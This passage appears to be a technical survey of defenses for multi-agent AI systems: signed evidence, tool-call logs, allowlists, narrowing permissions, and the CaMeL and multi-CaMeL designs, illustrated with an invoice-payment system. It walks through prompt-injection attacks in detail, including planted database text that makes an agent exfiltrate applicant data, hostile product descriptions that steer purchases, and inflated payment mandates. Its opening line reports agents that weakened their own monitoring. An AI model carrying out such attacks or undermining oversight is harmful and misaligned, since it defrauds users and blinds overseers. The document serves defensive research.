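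In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them, so no agent should have write access to the log of its own work.

### Proof-carrying messages

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, applies SLSA's principle to every claim that one agent makes to another. In this protocol, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, a claim such as "the tests passed" travels with records that somebody other than the sender wrote. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control the sending agent. It works like this:

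1. Before each tool call, the agent asks a separate service, the *signer*, for permission. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision in a Merkle log that the agent cannot write to.
2. For calls that matter, a separate *executor* runs the tool and reports the result straight to the signer.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support its claims, with their inclusion proofs and a signed checkpoint. The signer signs the whole message under that agent's identity and refuses to sign as anyone else.
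4. The receiver checks everything offline, using public keys it already trusts.

Some tools run inside the agent's own process, so the signer's only evidence of their results is the agent's report. The signer labels these results T1, or self-reported, and the executor's results T2. It assigns the label according to who logged in to deliver the result, so an agent can't change the label by writing "T2" in its report.

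The receiver gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven:** the evidence is genuine, and a record from someone other than the agent establishes the claim.
- **Unproven:** there is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or a record that the receiver can't match to the claim with certainty.
- **Failed:** the evidence is false or contradicts the claim, none of the records supports it, or the claim itself is malformed.

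The receiver rejects the whole message if a single claim fails. If a claim is unproven, the message gets through with a warning, and the receiver should treat that claim as the sender's word. This distinction matters because honest agents sometimes lack proof. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 got the warning and none was rejected.

However, removing evidence doesn't make a bad claim pass. For example, a sender might alter a test command so that it reports success even if the tests fail. The executor would correctly record that the command succeeded, but Ghosh treats such a command as malformed, so the claim fails with or without evidence.

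The current version supports only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a given host, and that it wrote a file with given contents. The ledger worker's report that an invoice matches a purchase order fits none of these, so developers would have to define a new type and write an exact procedure for checking it. It would be simpler to have the payment worker's harness look up the purchase order directly.

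### "This invoice was approved"

Approval, one of the four claims, is harder to prove than it looks. Suppose an email misleads the orchestrator, which orders a payment of 1,900 and claims that the finance manager approved it. The log shows that the manager did approve a call named "invoice-1900-approved". But agents name their own calls, and this one only asked to read a file, so the log entry doesn't prove that the manager approved the payment.

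An early draft of the protocol accepted this kind of evidence. The current one requires three linked records: the manager's approval, the request that the manager was answering, and the signer's decision about the original call, which names the tool. The receiver can also require the approval to cover the present order. The tool and all its arguments must then be the same, unless the manager's approval was for a grant, a signed permission that sets limits on what the sender may order. For the payment of 1,900 without a grant, the results would be:

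| Evidence attached to the order | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Unproven |
| The approval record alone | Failed |
| All three records, for reading a file | Failed |
| All three records, for a payment of 1,800 | Failed |
| All three records, for a payment whose amount and account remain hidden | Unproven |
| All three records, for paying 1,900 to this account | Proven |

The fifth case can arise because the log stores a keyed digest of each call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. The sender reveals only the arguments needed for a claim, so the payment worker doesn't learn about the other invoices.

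The approver must be a person named in the signer's configuration, and nobody can approve a call made by their own agent. The example needs a finance manager because the bookkeeper's approval does not count if the agents run under the bookkeeper's identity.

Proof of approval shows that the manager agreed to this payment, but the manager may have agreed because the ledger worker reported a false match. The approval also covers any later order with the same tool and arguments. The order should therefore include the invoice number, and the payment worker's harness should refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

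### 712 false messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, in which tools ran tests, fetched web pages and wrote files, and people answered requests for approval. Of these messages, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, edited records, replayed messages and altered permissions. The labels were based on what had actually happened, independently of any verifier's verdict.

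PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, passed 76 with a warning and accepted 10 (1.4%). Ghosh compared PCM with models of six deployed protocols. Two of these, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, carry signed authorizations for purchases. The others include SCITT, an internet standard for logging signed statements, and uAgents, a framework from the company Fetch.ai.

| Receiver | What it checks | False messages accepted |
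|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed agent cards | Who published the sender's card | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| Signed HTTP requests with replay checks | The sender, the time and repeated messages | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | Who authorized the purchase, and its limits | 509 |
| AP2 | Who authorized the purchase, and its limits | 504 |
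| AP2, SCITT and signed HTTP requests together | All of the above for these three | 365 |
| PCM | Whether independent records support each claim | 10 |

The sender's signature helps little here because the sender is the one lying and can sign a false claim. SCITT detects forged records but has no rule for deciding whether a genuine record supports the claim attached to it, so a sender can attach a real record of one event to a false claim about another.

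The gap between PCM and the other protocols comes partly from which lies were chosen. Ghosh created PCM, the signer, the benchmark and the models of the rival protocols, and based those models on the published specifications without running the real software. AP2 is designed to authorize purchases, and 450 of the lies concern tests, hosts and files, which it doesn't cover. Of the other 262 lies, which concern approvals and permissions, the AP2 model accepted 54 and PCM accepted none. The AP2 model rejected another 63 only because the benchmark didn't supply the necessary data, so AP2's figure could be as high as 117.

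PCM's score also comes from a test that helped shape it. In the first run, it accepted 23 of 687 lies. One flaw let a receiver accept a person's approval of a $5 refund as approval of a $50 one, and the rule about covering the present order fixed this. Another involved an internet address with an extra zero, which two common programs read as two different addresses. PCM now treats such addresses as unproven. Ghosh fixed these problems, added 47 messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again, so nobody has yet measured how PCM handles lies that its designer did not anticipate.

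Even after the fixes, PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. It failed to meet the target of accepting no lies, and it proved 97.4% of honest claims with independent evidence, short of the 99% target. Of 83 honest messages, it accepted 69, passed 12 with a warning and rejected two, in which the agent had reached a website that returned "page not found". It also rejected 18 of another 35 true messages that used unusual formats.

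The overhead is modest. A message with one claim and its proof is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, but the sender may have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records.

The larger drawback is that everyone has to trust the signer. In the current version, a single key signs messages, permissions and checkpoints, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Witnesses would help expose forged checkpoints, but not forged messages or permissions.

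### Stale evidence

In all ten lies that PCM accepted, the sender cited genuine evidence that was out of date. In five, tests had passed but then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM checks only whether something happened, so it counted all ten claims as proven. By the same logic, it would still count a manager's approval after the manager had withdrawn it.

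Ghosh suggests three checks that a receiver can make now. It can set a maximum age for evidence and apply it to the oldest record, since a sender can always add newer ones. If it knows when the subject of the claim last changed, it can reject any evidence from before that change. And if the claim is about a file that the receiver holds, it can compute the file's digest, which settles the question.

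Ghosh has also designed a more general solution for a later version. The signer would add the position and hash of the sender's latest record to each message, and the sender would have to attach every record from the cited event up to that point. Those records form a hash chain, so leaving one out would break the chain. The proof would grow by about a kilobyte for each record after the cited event. It would also cover only the sender's own run, so it would not show whether the manager had withdrawn the approval through a different system.

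A payment worker's harness can avoid most of this by checking the current status in the approval system just before it pays. PCM's offline proofs are more useful when the receiver can't reach that system, for example because the two belong to different companies.

### Logging every tool call

PCM attaches evidence to messages. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, protect the tool call itself. They work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, which doesn't require signatures on calls. Their manifest describes a single call, unlike the list of user requirements that Chen and colleagues sign. It has three parts:

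M = (Mᵤ, Mₘ, τ)

In the manifest, Mᵤ holds what the user can see, such as the task. Mₘ holds the tool, its inputs and the permitted scope, and τ is the time. A program checks the manifest against a policy and rejects it if it breaks any rule. Otherwise, the program converts the manifest to canonical form and signs it with a key that the model cannot access. A second check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and the system then adds the manifest to a Merkle log.

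In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98% of invalid ones, including expired, altered and repeated calls. Verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average in each of four simulated settings. Jamshidi and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Invalid calls accepted | Repeated calls detected | Completeness of the audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
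| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Without signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Without time checks | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| Without canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

It makes sense that removing the log barely affects which calls get through but leaves an auditor able to account for less than half as much. The exact figures are less trustworthy. A correct program should reject every bad signature and expired date, so the 0.8% needs an explanation that the paper doesn't give. The table describing the set-up still has placeholders for the signature algorithm, the model settings and the number of runs. The paper also gives two formulas for the log's root, one for a Merkle tree and one for a hash chain, and a hash chain can't provide the short proofs the paper describes.

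About a fifth of verifications failed at every workload size, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute mainly to delays in updating every component about which keys were no longer valid. If legitimate calls fail at close to that rate, operators will be tempted to switch the check off.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four model vendors it examined sign part of what their models produce. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain a model's reasoning, and Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also apply to tool calls. Each vendor's servers use the signatures to recognize the model's own output when a developer sends it back. Outsiders can't use them to verify where a tool call came from, so an auditor of the invoice system could not rely on them.

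### Signed records for shared workflows

Records can also come from agents that the user has never dealt with. Some systems collect *trajectories*, step-by-step records of how agents completed their tasks, and have a model condense them into reusable workflows. If the invoice system downloaded a workflow for paying suppliers, an attacker who controlled the collection could remove the ledger check from the workflow, which would affect every firm that used it.

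*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) measured the damage from deleting, adding, changing or reordering workflow steps. It tested three small, older models on mathematics, programming and fact-checking. In the worst case, LongChat-13B's accuracy on math problems fell from 83.53% to 10.37% after an attacker reordered the steps.

In their defense, each agent signs its trajectories before uploading them. An agent that downloads a workflow also receives some of the trajectories behind it. It checks their signatures, but these don't cover the workflow, because a model wrote that later. A program therefore checks whether its steps come in a compatible order, and a language model judges whether each step agrees with the trajectories. The agent accepts a step v only if the share of trajectories that support it,

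α = (number of trajectories consistent with v) / (number retrieved),

exceeds a set threshold.

On average, this detected 79.97% of altered workflows, well above the three comparison methods. It also rejected about 15% of valid ones. A second table lists slightly lower detection rates for the same model on the same data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Results improved with more trajectories up to about ten, but barely improved beyond that.

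An agent saves time by fetching trajectories only for the branch of the workflow it is about to follow. This cut the delay by 71% on average, but the slowest cases still took more than six minutes. In a separate test, the checks added 8% to 20% to the time per task.

By PCM's standard, these trajectories are all self-reported, and a compromised agent can sign a false one. Li and colleagues therefore assume that most contributors are honest and filter out trajectories that conflict with the rest. In a test where 10% of trajectories were false, the filter classified 92.78% correctly.

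The attacker may also control which trajectories the agent sees. Suppose most firms check the purchase order before paying, but a few honest ones skip this for small, regular bills. A compromised collection could remove the check from the workflow and send only the trajectories of those few firms. All the signatures would be valid, and the workflow would agree with every trajectory the agent received. The tests covered changes to a workflow's steps but did not include this attack. One remedy would be to put every trajectory in a witnessed log and let the agent pick its own random sample.

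## Task allowlists and permissions that narrow with each delegation

An order can be authentic, unaltered and fully logged, and still be one that no worker should carry out. To block such orders, a *task allowlist* specifies the tasks each agent may perform and the tools and arguments it may use, and the harness refuses everything else.

### An allowlist for the invoice system

| Worker | Tools it may call | Limits on the arguments |
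|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read an email | This mailbox only |
| Ledger worker | Look up a purchase order, look up a vendor | No changes to either record |
| Payment worker | Pay an invoice | The account comes from the vendor register, the invoice is unpaid, and all payments in the task total at most 5,000 |

Before each call, the harness compares the tool and its arguments with the worker's row in the allowlist. An order to pay an unregistered company fails because the register has no account for that company, however convincing the email requesting payment was. A hijacked invoice reader can't pay anyone because its row contains no payment tool.

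The limit of 5,000 has to apply to the running total for the task. If it applied to each call, a misled orchestrator could order ten payments of 5,000 and pass the check every time. With the running total, the two legitimate payments leave 800, and the harness refuses any further payment that would exceed the remaining amount.

The list can't detect a false match reported by the ledger worker, so the harness still has to look up the purchase order itself before paying.

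### Limiting which agent acts next

The table also doesn't restrict the order of steps. The payment worker is allowed to pay, so if a false error message makes the orchestrator skip the ledger check, the payment still breaks no rule. A *transition allowlist* specifies which steps may follow each step. In the invoice system, the invoice reader is followed by the ledger worker and then the payment worker. The harness records the last completed step for each invoice and won't start a payment until the ledger check is finished.

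Addington's *From Playbooks to Decisions* uses fixed transitions for agents that respond to cyberattacks. A "hunter" agent proposes an action, a policy agent evaluates it, and a "responder" acts only if it receives a signed grant for that proposal. A language model can suggest how to interpret the rules, but only a rule engine can approve a grant. In 100 injection attempts against the hunter, the responder never carried out a forbidden action. This was close to guaranteed, because the forbidden actions broke written rules that the engine checks. Addington did not test what happens when an attacker controls the policy agent.

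One set of transitions can be reused for years if the job is always the same, but a general assistant needs a new set for each request. ControlValve, the comparison system in *Kaer*'s tests, fixes the order of agents before work begins. It completed only about half of the test tasks, but every task required a change of plan, which is the hardest case for a fixed order.

A more flexible option is to let the orchestrator choose each step and have another model judge whether the step serves the user's goal. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues ran this kind of alignment check on plans for 14 business requests. The check passed every step, even in plans that broke company policy, because each step helped fulfill the request. Control-flow hijacking would probably pass the check for the same reason, since the false error message makes the extra step look necessary.

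### Planning before reading anything else

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, fix more than the order of the agents. Their system turns the user's request into a short program before it reads anything else, even the descriptions of the installed apps. Those descriptions can be hostile too. In an attack on an earlier system, the description of one ride-hailing app told the planner to leave out a competitor, and the planner did so. ACE works like this:

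1. A model that sees only the request writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan calls placeholder apps, which the model invents as it needs them.
2. A model matches each placeholder with a real app. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't rule out another app.
3. Code traces where data could flow and rejects any plan that breaks the user's rules, for example by sending bank details to an app cleared only for personal data.
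4. Each app runs in its own container and returns its result as a typed value, such as a number or a string. No result enters the context of the model that plans or matches.

A plan for the invoices might look like this:

```
def main():
    count: int = CountInvoices()
    for i in range(count):
        invoice: str = ReadInvoice(index=i)
        ok: bool = MatchesOrder(invoice=invoice)
        if ok:
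            PayVendor(invoice=invoice)
```

An email could make ReadInvoice return a false amount, but it couldn't add a call to the program or remove the check.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains instructions to use a different tool. None of its 1,054 attack cases caused an attacker's tool to run. ACE completed 75.2% of the tasks in its best configuration. Most failures came from matching, where ACE found the right app 82.1% of the time. With GPT-4o doing both the planning and the matching, the completion rate was only 47.2%. Newer models would probably do better at matching, but the security result shouldn't depend on the model, because the hostile text never reaches the planner.

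*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and compares each call with a list from a separate planner. That planner receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the expected calls and their arguments. Code allows any call that matches the list exactly and blocks any call to a tool that isn't on it. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a model decides whether the difference is harmless, as when the agent writes "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

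On the same benchmark, PlanGuard reduced attack success from 72.8% to zero for an agent that had been told to obey commands in tool results. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the model reduced these rates to 1.0% and 3.3%.

These tests provide little evidence of how well the model judges arguments, because exact matching had already stopped every attack. Arguments matter most for payments. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the correct payee or amount. The checking model also reads the reasoning of an agent that has read the email. A false account number would look normal in the account field.

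| System | Fixed in advance | What hostile content might still affect |
|---|---|---|
| ControlValve | The permitted order of agents | What an agent does during its turn |
| ACE | The whole program | The values in the program, and so which branch runs |
| PlanGuard | The expected tools and arguments | The order and number of calls, and any argument the model accepts |

ACE's approach is the best fit for the invoice system because the steps are the same each time and only the values change. It is less suited to research tasks, where the next step often depends on a document's contents.

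### Permissions attached to the task

The payment worker's row in the allowlist is the same whether the bookkeeper asked for payments or only for a summary. One solution is to send the user's permissions along with the task.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, do this by signing every instruction that one agent derives from another. Each signed prompt has five parts:

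P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

Here id identifies the prompt, parent identifies the prompt it came from, and σ is a signature over the other parts and some metadata. Every prompt also carries the text of the user's original request, so a model can estimate how far the task has drifted from it.

The policy has a set of allowed resources A, a set of denied resources D, and constraints C, such as a spending limit. When an agent derives a new prompt, the child's policy combines the parent's with the one requested:

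- A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(requested)
- D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(requested)
- C(child) = the stricter of the two constraints

The policies of the tool and the organization narrow the result in the same way. Suppose an email misleads the orchestrator into asking for far too much:

| | Bookkeeper's request | Orchestrator asks for | Payment worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read mail, read ledger, pay | Pay, add a vendor | Pay |
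| Denied | Change the register | Nothing | Change the register |
| Limit | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Each child receives the intersection of its parent's allowed set and its own, and the union of their denials, so it can't have a permission its parent lacks, however long the chain of delegation. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that this holds no matter what the models do.

The proof assumes that every child policy was computed by this rule. The published checking algorithm verifies the caller's signature, then combines the policy attached to the call with those of the tool and the organization. It doesn't recompute the child's policy from the parent's. A compromised agent that could sign its own policies might therefore attach a wider one, leaving only the tool's and organization's policies to stop it. In the invoice system, the harness should compute and sign each child policy and keep the signing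 key away from the agents.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their design detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They give one representative attack per category and leave the full evaluation details to later appendices, so it is hard to judge how demanding the tests were. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform runs the design.

A companion paper by the same two authors, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), applies these rules whenever an agent calls a tool, a model or a data source. Adapters of 200 to 500 lines connect the system to nine frameworks and protocols: MCP, A2A, OpenAI, Claude, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack. A policy can also require signed proof that an earlier step is complete, so the firm could forbid payment until the ledger check has finished. In 174 test cases, the system caught every violation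 and raised no false alarms.

The paper also estimates that a firm with M users and N resources needs only about log M + N policies, instead of M × N rules. This estimate looks too low, because log M counts the levels in the organization, not the groups. A firm of 4,096 people divided into groups of eight has four levels above the individual but 585 groups, any of which might need its own policy.

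### Tokens that only get narrower

A *macaroon*, a type of access token, builds the narrowing into the token itself. The payment service has a secret key K and issues a token with the value t₀ = HMAC(K, id). Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction r and compute a new value from the old one:

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose the orchestrator's harness holds a token limited to 5,000. The harness adds the restriction "invoice 17 only, at most 1,800" and gives the payment worker the restrictions but only the newest value. The worker can add more restrictions, but to remove one it would need an earlier value, which it can't work out from the newest. The payment service starts from K, recomputes the chain, and rejects the token if any restriction has changed or disappeared.

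Unlike a signed prompt, a macaroon needs no trusted program to compute each narrower policy. But anyone who steals it can use it within its restrictions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that whoever deploys a general-purpose token like this must decide who may use it and whether it works more than once. For a payment, the restrictions should therefore include a named recipient, an expiry time and a limit of one use.

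### Harmful plans made of permitted steps

All of these controls can allow a harmful plan if they permit each of its steps. Ahad and colleagues studied this with 14 routine-sounding requests in finance, security and human resources. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, divided each request into three steps. In one case, board members wanted live figures on their own devices, and the plan was to extract customer records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is ordinary office work, but together the steps send personal data outside the company without the required agreement.

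Ahad and colleagues report that 10 of the 14 requests (71%) led to a plan that broke company policy although its individual steps looked acceptable. Their detailed results show only nine such cases and list the tenth as one where the problem was visible in a single step.

"Acceptable" here means that two safety classifiers flagged nothing. A third classifier flagged 16 of the 42 steps, but it flagged steps in harmless plans about as often. A language model that checked the plans step by step found a violating step in all 14. The study therefore shows that general safety classifiers are a poor substitute for company policy, but it does not rule out checking individual steps.

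The proposed defense has a model compare the whole plan with the company's policies before any worker starts. It caught all ten harmful plans, but a plan counted as harmful only if this same model called it unsafe, so it couldn't have missed any. Simple data-flow rules, which provide more independent evidence, flagged nine of the ten plans and none of eight harmless ones.

This study did not test an allowlist, but one that permitted all three steps would have allowed the plan. Blocking it requires a rule about combinations of steps, such as ACE's check on where data can flow. Payments need such rules too. If the firm requires a manager's approval above 2,500, a vendor could split a bill for 4,800 into two invoices of 2,400. Neither invoice would need approval on its own, so the harness should add up payments to the same vendor over a week or a month.

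### Valid payment mandates for unwanted purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, narrows an agent's authority in online shopping through signed authorizations called *mandates*. In version 0.2, released in April 2026, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an *open mandate* that sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees, and includes the shopping agent's public key. The agent later signs a *closed mandate* for one checkout, and the merchant and the payment services verify that it stays within the open mandate's limits.

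These checks can all succeed when the open mandate is wrong. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrate this with a user who wants a camera for at most $50:

1. The merchant's terms claim that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
2. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open mandate, which now allows $80 to anyone.
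3. A worker that should report such differences stays silent, because an earlier update to its prompt lets it accept them if the context seems to justify them.
4. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom for checkout and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Every signature is valid, and the closed mandate is within the open one. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and state plainly when any payee is allowed. It should also reject a maximum above the user's own limit. A fixed rule outside the model should decide when to warn the user, so that nobody can weaken it by rewording a prompt.

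Louck and colleagues measured how much the mandate's limits help in version 0.2. AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for users who are present leaves the limits empty, and the accompanying software treats an empty list as satisfied. The other sets a list of payees and a price ceiling. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to purchases that hostile product descriptions had altered, using results from 27 models:

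| What the description changed | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The payment goes to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| The price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejects all of them |
| The cart has an extra item at the same total | 597 | The ceiling accepts all of them |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejects all of them, but a generous budget doesn't |

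Comparing the cart with the products on display catches the extra items, but it doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong product from the display. In one attack, the product description falsely claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent recommended the expensive one in 73.3% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the sample agents' default model. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Comparing carts with the display rejected none of the 68 altered carts tested, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

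Louck and colleagues therefore suggest asking the user whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts because the promoted product always cost more. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that gave no budget, but none of the eight that gave one. An attacker who matches the cheapest price would not trigger the question.

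The invoice system has an advantage here because a purchase order records what the firm wants before any vendor's email arrives. A shopper who types "buy me a good camera" gives the agent much less to check against.

### Who writes the list

Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach, since even perfect enforcement can't correct a bad policy. Forgotten entries are particularly dangerous because, in the policy language of *Authenticated Workflows*, a missing policy adds no restrictions. AP2's software similarly accepts an empty list of limits. The harness should refuse any action that moves money if it can't find a rule for it.

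Developers can write an allowlist for a recurring job, such as paying invoices. They know which tools are dangerous, but they can't foresee every request. A model can write a list for each new request, as in ACE and PlanGuard, but it will sometimes omit a tool the task needs or include an unnecessary one.

The two methods work well together if the harness permits only what is on both lists. Developers set the outer limits for each worker, and a model that has seen only the user's request narrows them for the task. The developers' limits still hold if the model includes too much, but if it includes too little, the task stops and somebody has to step in. The model should never be able to extend the developers' list, even when a worker gives a good reason.

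Some tasks will still fall outside both lists. Suppose a vendor sends a credit note, and the correct response is to reduce the next payment. The payment worker has no tool for this, so the harness should stop and show the bookkeeper which action it refused and why. The bookkeeper can then reduce the payment by hand. If credit notes arrive every week, the developers should add a tool for them, with its own limits and a test.

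For urgent exceptions, Rajagopalan and Rao have an administrator create a temporary group whose permissions expire. They don't allow anyone to override a policy, because their proofs would no longer hold. The invoice system could use the same method to let a colleague approve payments while the finance manager is away, with the permission ending automatically on a set date.

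## Separating instructions from data when one agent calls another

Permissions limit what a misled worker can do, but they don't stop hostile text from misleading it. ACE keeps such text away from its only planner, but in the invoice system each worker is a language model that plans its own part of the job, and the order it receives may quote a stranger's email.

### CaMeL for a single agent

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name but never reads them.

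This design still lets an attacker change the data used in each step. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on such values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

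1. A planning model sees only trusted text, such as the user's request, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a security policy.

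If one agent did the whole invoice job, its program might contain these lines:

```
email = read_email(1)
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the vendor, amount and order number", email)
pay(vendor=invoice.vendor, amount=invoice.amount)
```

As in ACE, an email can't add a line to this program, but it can supply a false amount, which only a policy can catch. The interpreter records that the amount came from an email, so a policy could require the bookkeeper's approval before the payment. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

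On AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Those tests used a single agent.

### A successful attack on three protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from an orchestrator, a database worker and a notification worker. Each ran CaMeL without policies, using GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the quarantined model. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database also contained a planted request to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack went like this:

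1. The database worker's program ran the query and returned the result, including the planted request. The worker's planning model never saw it.
2. The orchestrator's program had the quarantined model summarize the result. The orchestrator's planning model never saw the summary.
3. The program inserted the summary into a sentence that ordered the notification worker to send it to Julie.
4. The notification worker treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted text and wrote a program with two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outside address.

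The first two programs were the same with and without the attack. The failure happened between agents, when text that the orchestrator had treated as untrusted became part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The invoice system would have the same problem if the orchestrator wrote "pay this invoice" and pasted in the invoice reader's report.

Protecting each agent separately still helps when the attack has to take over the agent that first reads the hostile text. For example, the attack in *OMNI-LEAK* uses planted public data to make a database worker query a private database. It failed against CaMeL agents in all five trials, a small sample, but the result makes sense because the worker's program was complete before it read the planted data.

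### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a *control-flow plan* as a program, specified in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given what earlier tools return. An agent or system has *control-flow integrity* if it can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new branch.

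They consider systems arranged as a tree, in which each worker has one parent that calls it like a tool. They claim that if such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, it lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has control-flow integrity.

The proof starts with an agent A that can use the untrusted tool. There are two cases:

- **A has a worker below it.** Some request makes A call the tool and put the result into its instruction to the worker. The worker's plan then depends on untrusted data.
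- **A has a parent.** Some request makes the parent call A, receive the untrusted data, and call A again with an instruction containing that data. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

The second case could happen if the orchestrator asked the invoice reader what a vendor's email said, then told it to open whichever attachment the email mentioned.

Both cases rely on an *expressivity assumption*. For any agent and any of its tools, some request must make the agent call the tool and return the result. For any two calls, some request must make the agent use the result of the first in the second. This assumption is mild for agents that send each other free text, but the proof fails if the harness keeps tool results out of the instructions that a worker's planning model reads.

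The claim is also only that at least one request exposes the system by letting untrusted text reach a worker's planning model. Other requests may not do this, and the model may not obey the text.

### Two channels between agents

As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose *Multi-CaMeL*, which splits each handoff into a *message* and *variables*. The worker's planning model reads the message, which holds the instruction. Everything derived from tool results goes in the variables. The planning model can't see their values, which the worker's program fetches while it runs.

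The interpreter ensures that no message depends on any tool output and that a variable keeps its provenance when it moves to another agent.

The unsafe version of the invoice handoff looks like this:

```
report = invoice_reader("Return the details of the next invoice.")
payment_worker(f"Pay this invoice: {report}")
```

With multi-CaMeL, and with the ledger check included, it could look like this:

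```
invoice = invoice_reader(
    message="Return the vendor, amount and order number "
            "of the next invoice.",
    variables={})

answer = ledger_worker(
    message="Answer yes if the invoice matches a purchase order "
            "and the vendor is registered. Otherwise answer no.",
    variables={"invoice": invoice})

if answer == "yes":
    payment_worker(
        message="Pay the invoice. All payments in this task "
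                "may total at most 5,000.",
        variables={"invoice": invoice})
```

The orchestrator's planning model wrote every message based on the bookkeeper's request, before any agent opened an email. If an email contains a false error notice, the notice stays inside `invoice`. No planning model reads it, so no agent adds a step to deal with it.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. Replacing each call to a worker with that worker's own program produces a single plan for the whole system, and that plan depends only on trusted text. The second rule is for policies. It lets the payment worker's interpreter detect that an amount came from an email two agents earlier. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so they did not measure how much this helps.

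The first rule also applies to the firm's own records. When a vendor's name comes from the register, the orchestrator has to pass it as a variable rather than write it into a message.

All of this depends on the interpreter tracking values correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an untrusted condition is true. If the condition is false, the variable keeps its trusted label, although its value reveals something about the untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap. The gap probably does little harm to messages, because untrusted data could only select between texts the planning model had written.

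Another gap looks more serious for multi-CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the result trusted. The orchestrator built its message to the notification worker this way, so anyone who adapts the interpreter should test this case first. Garby and colleagues have written their own interpreter, with machine-checked proofs that rule out flaws of this kind.

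### What multi-CaMeL stopped

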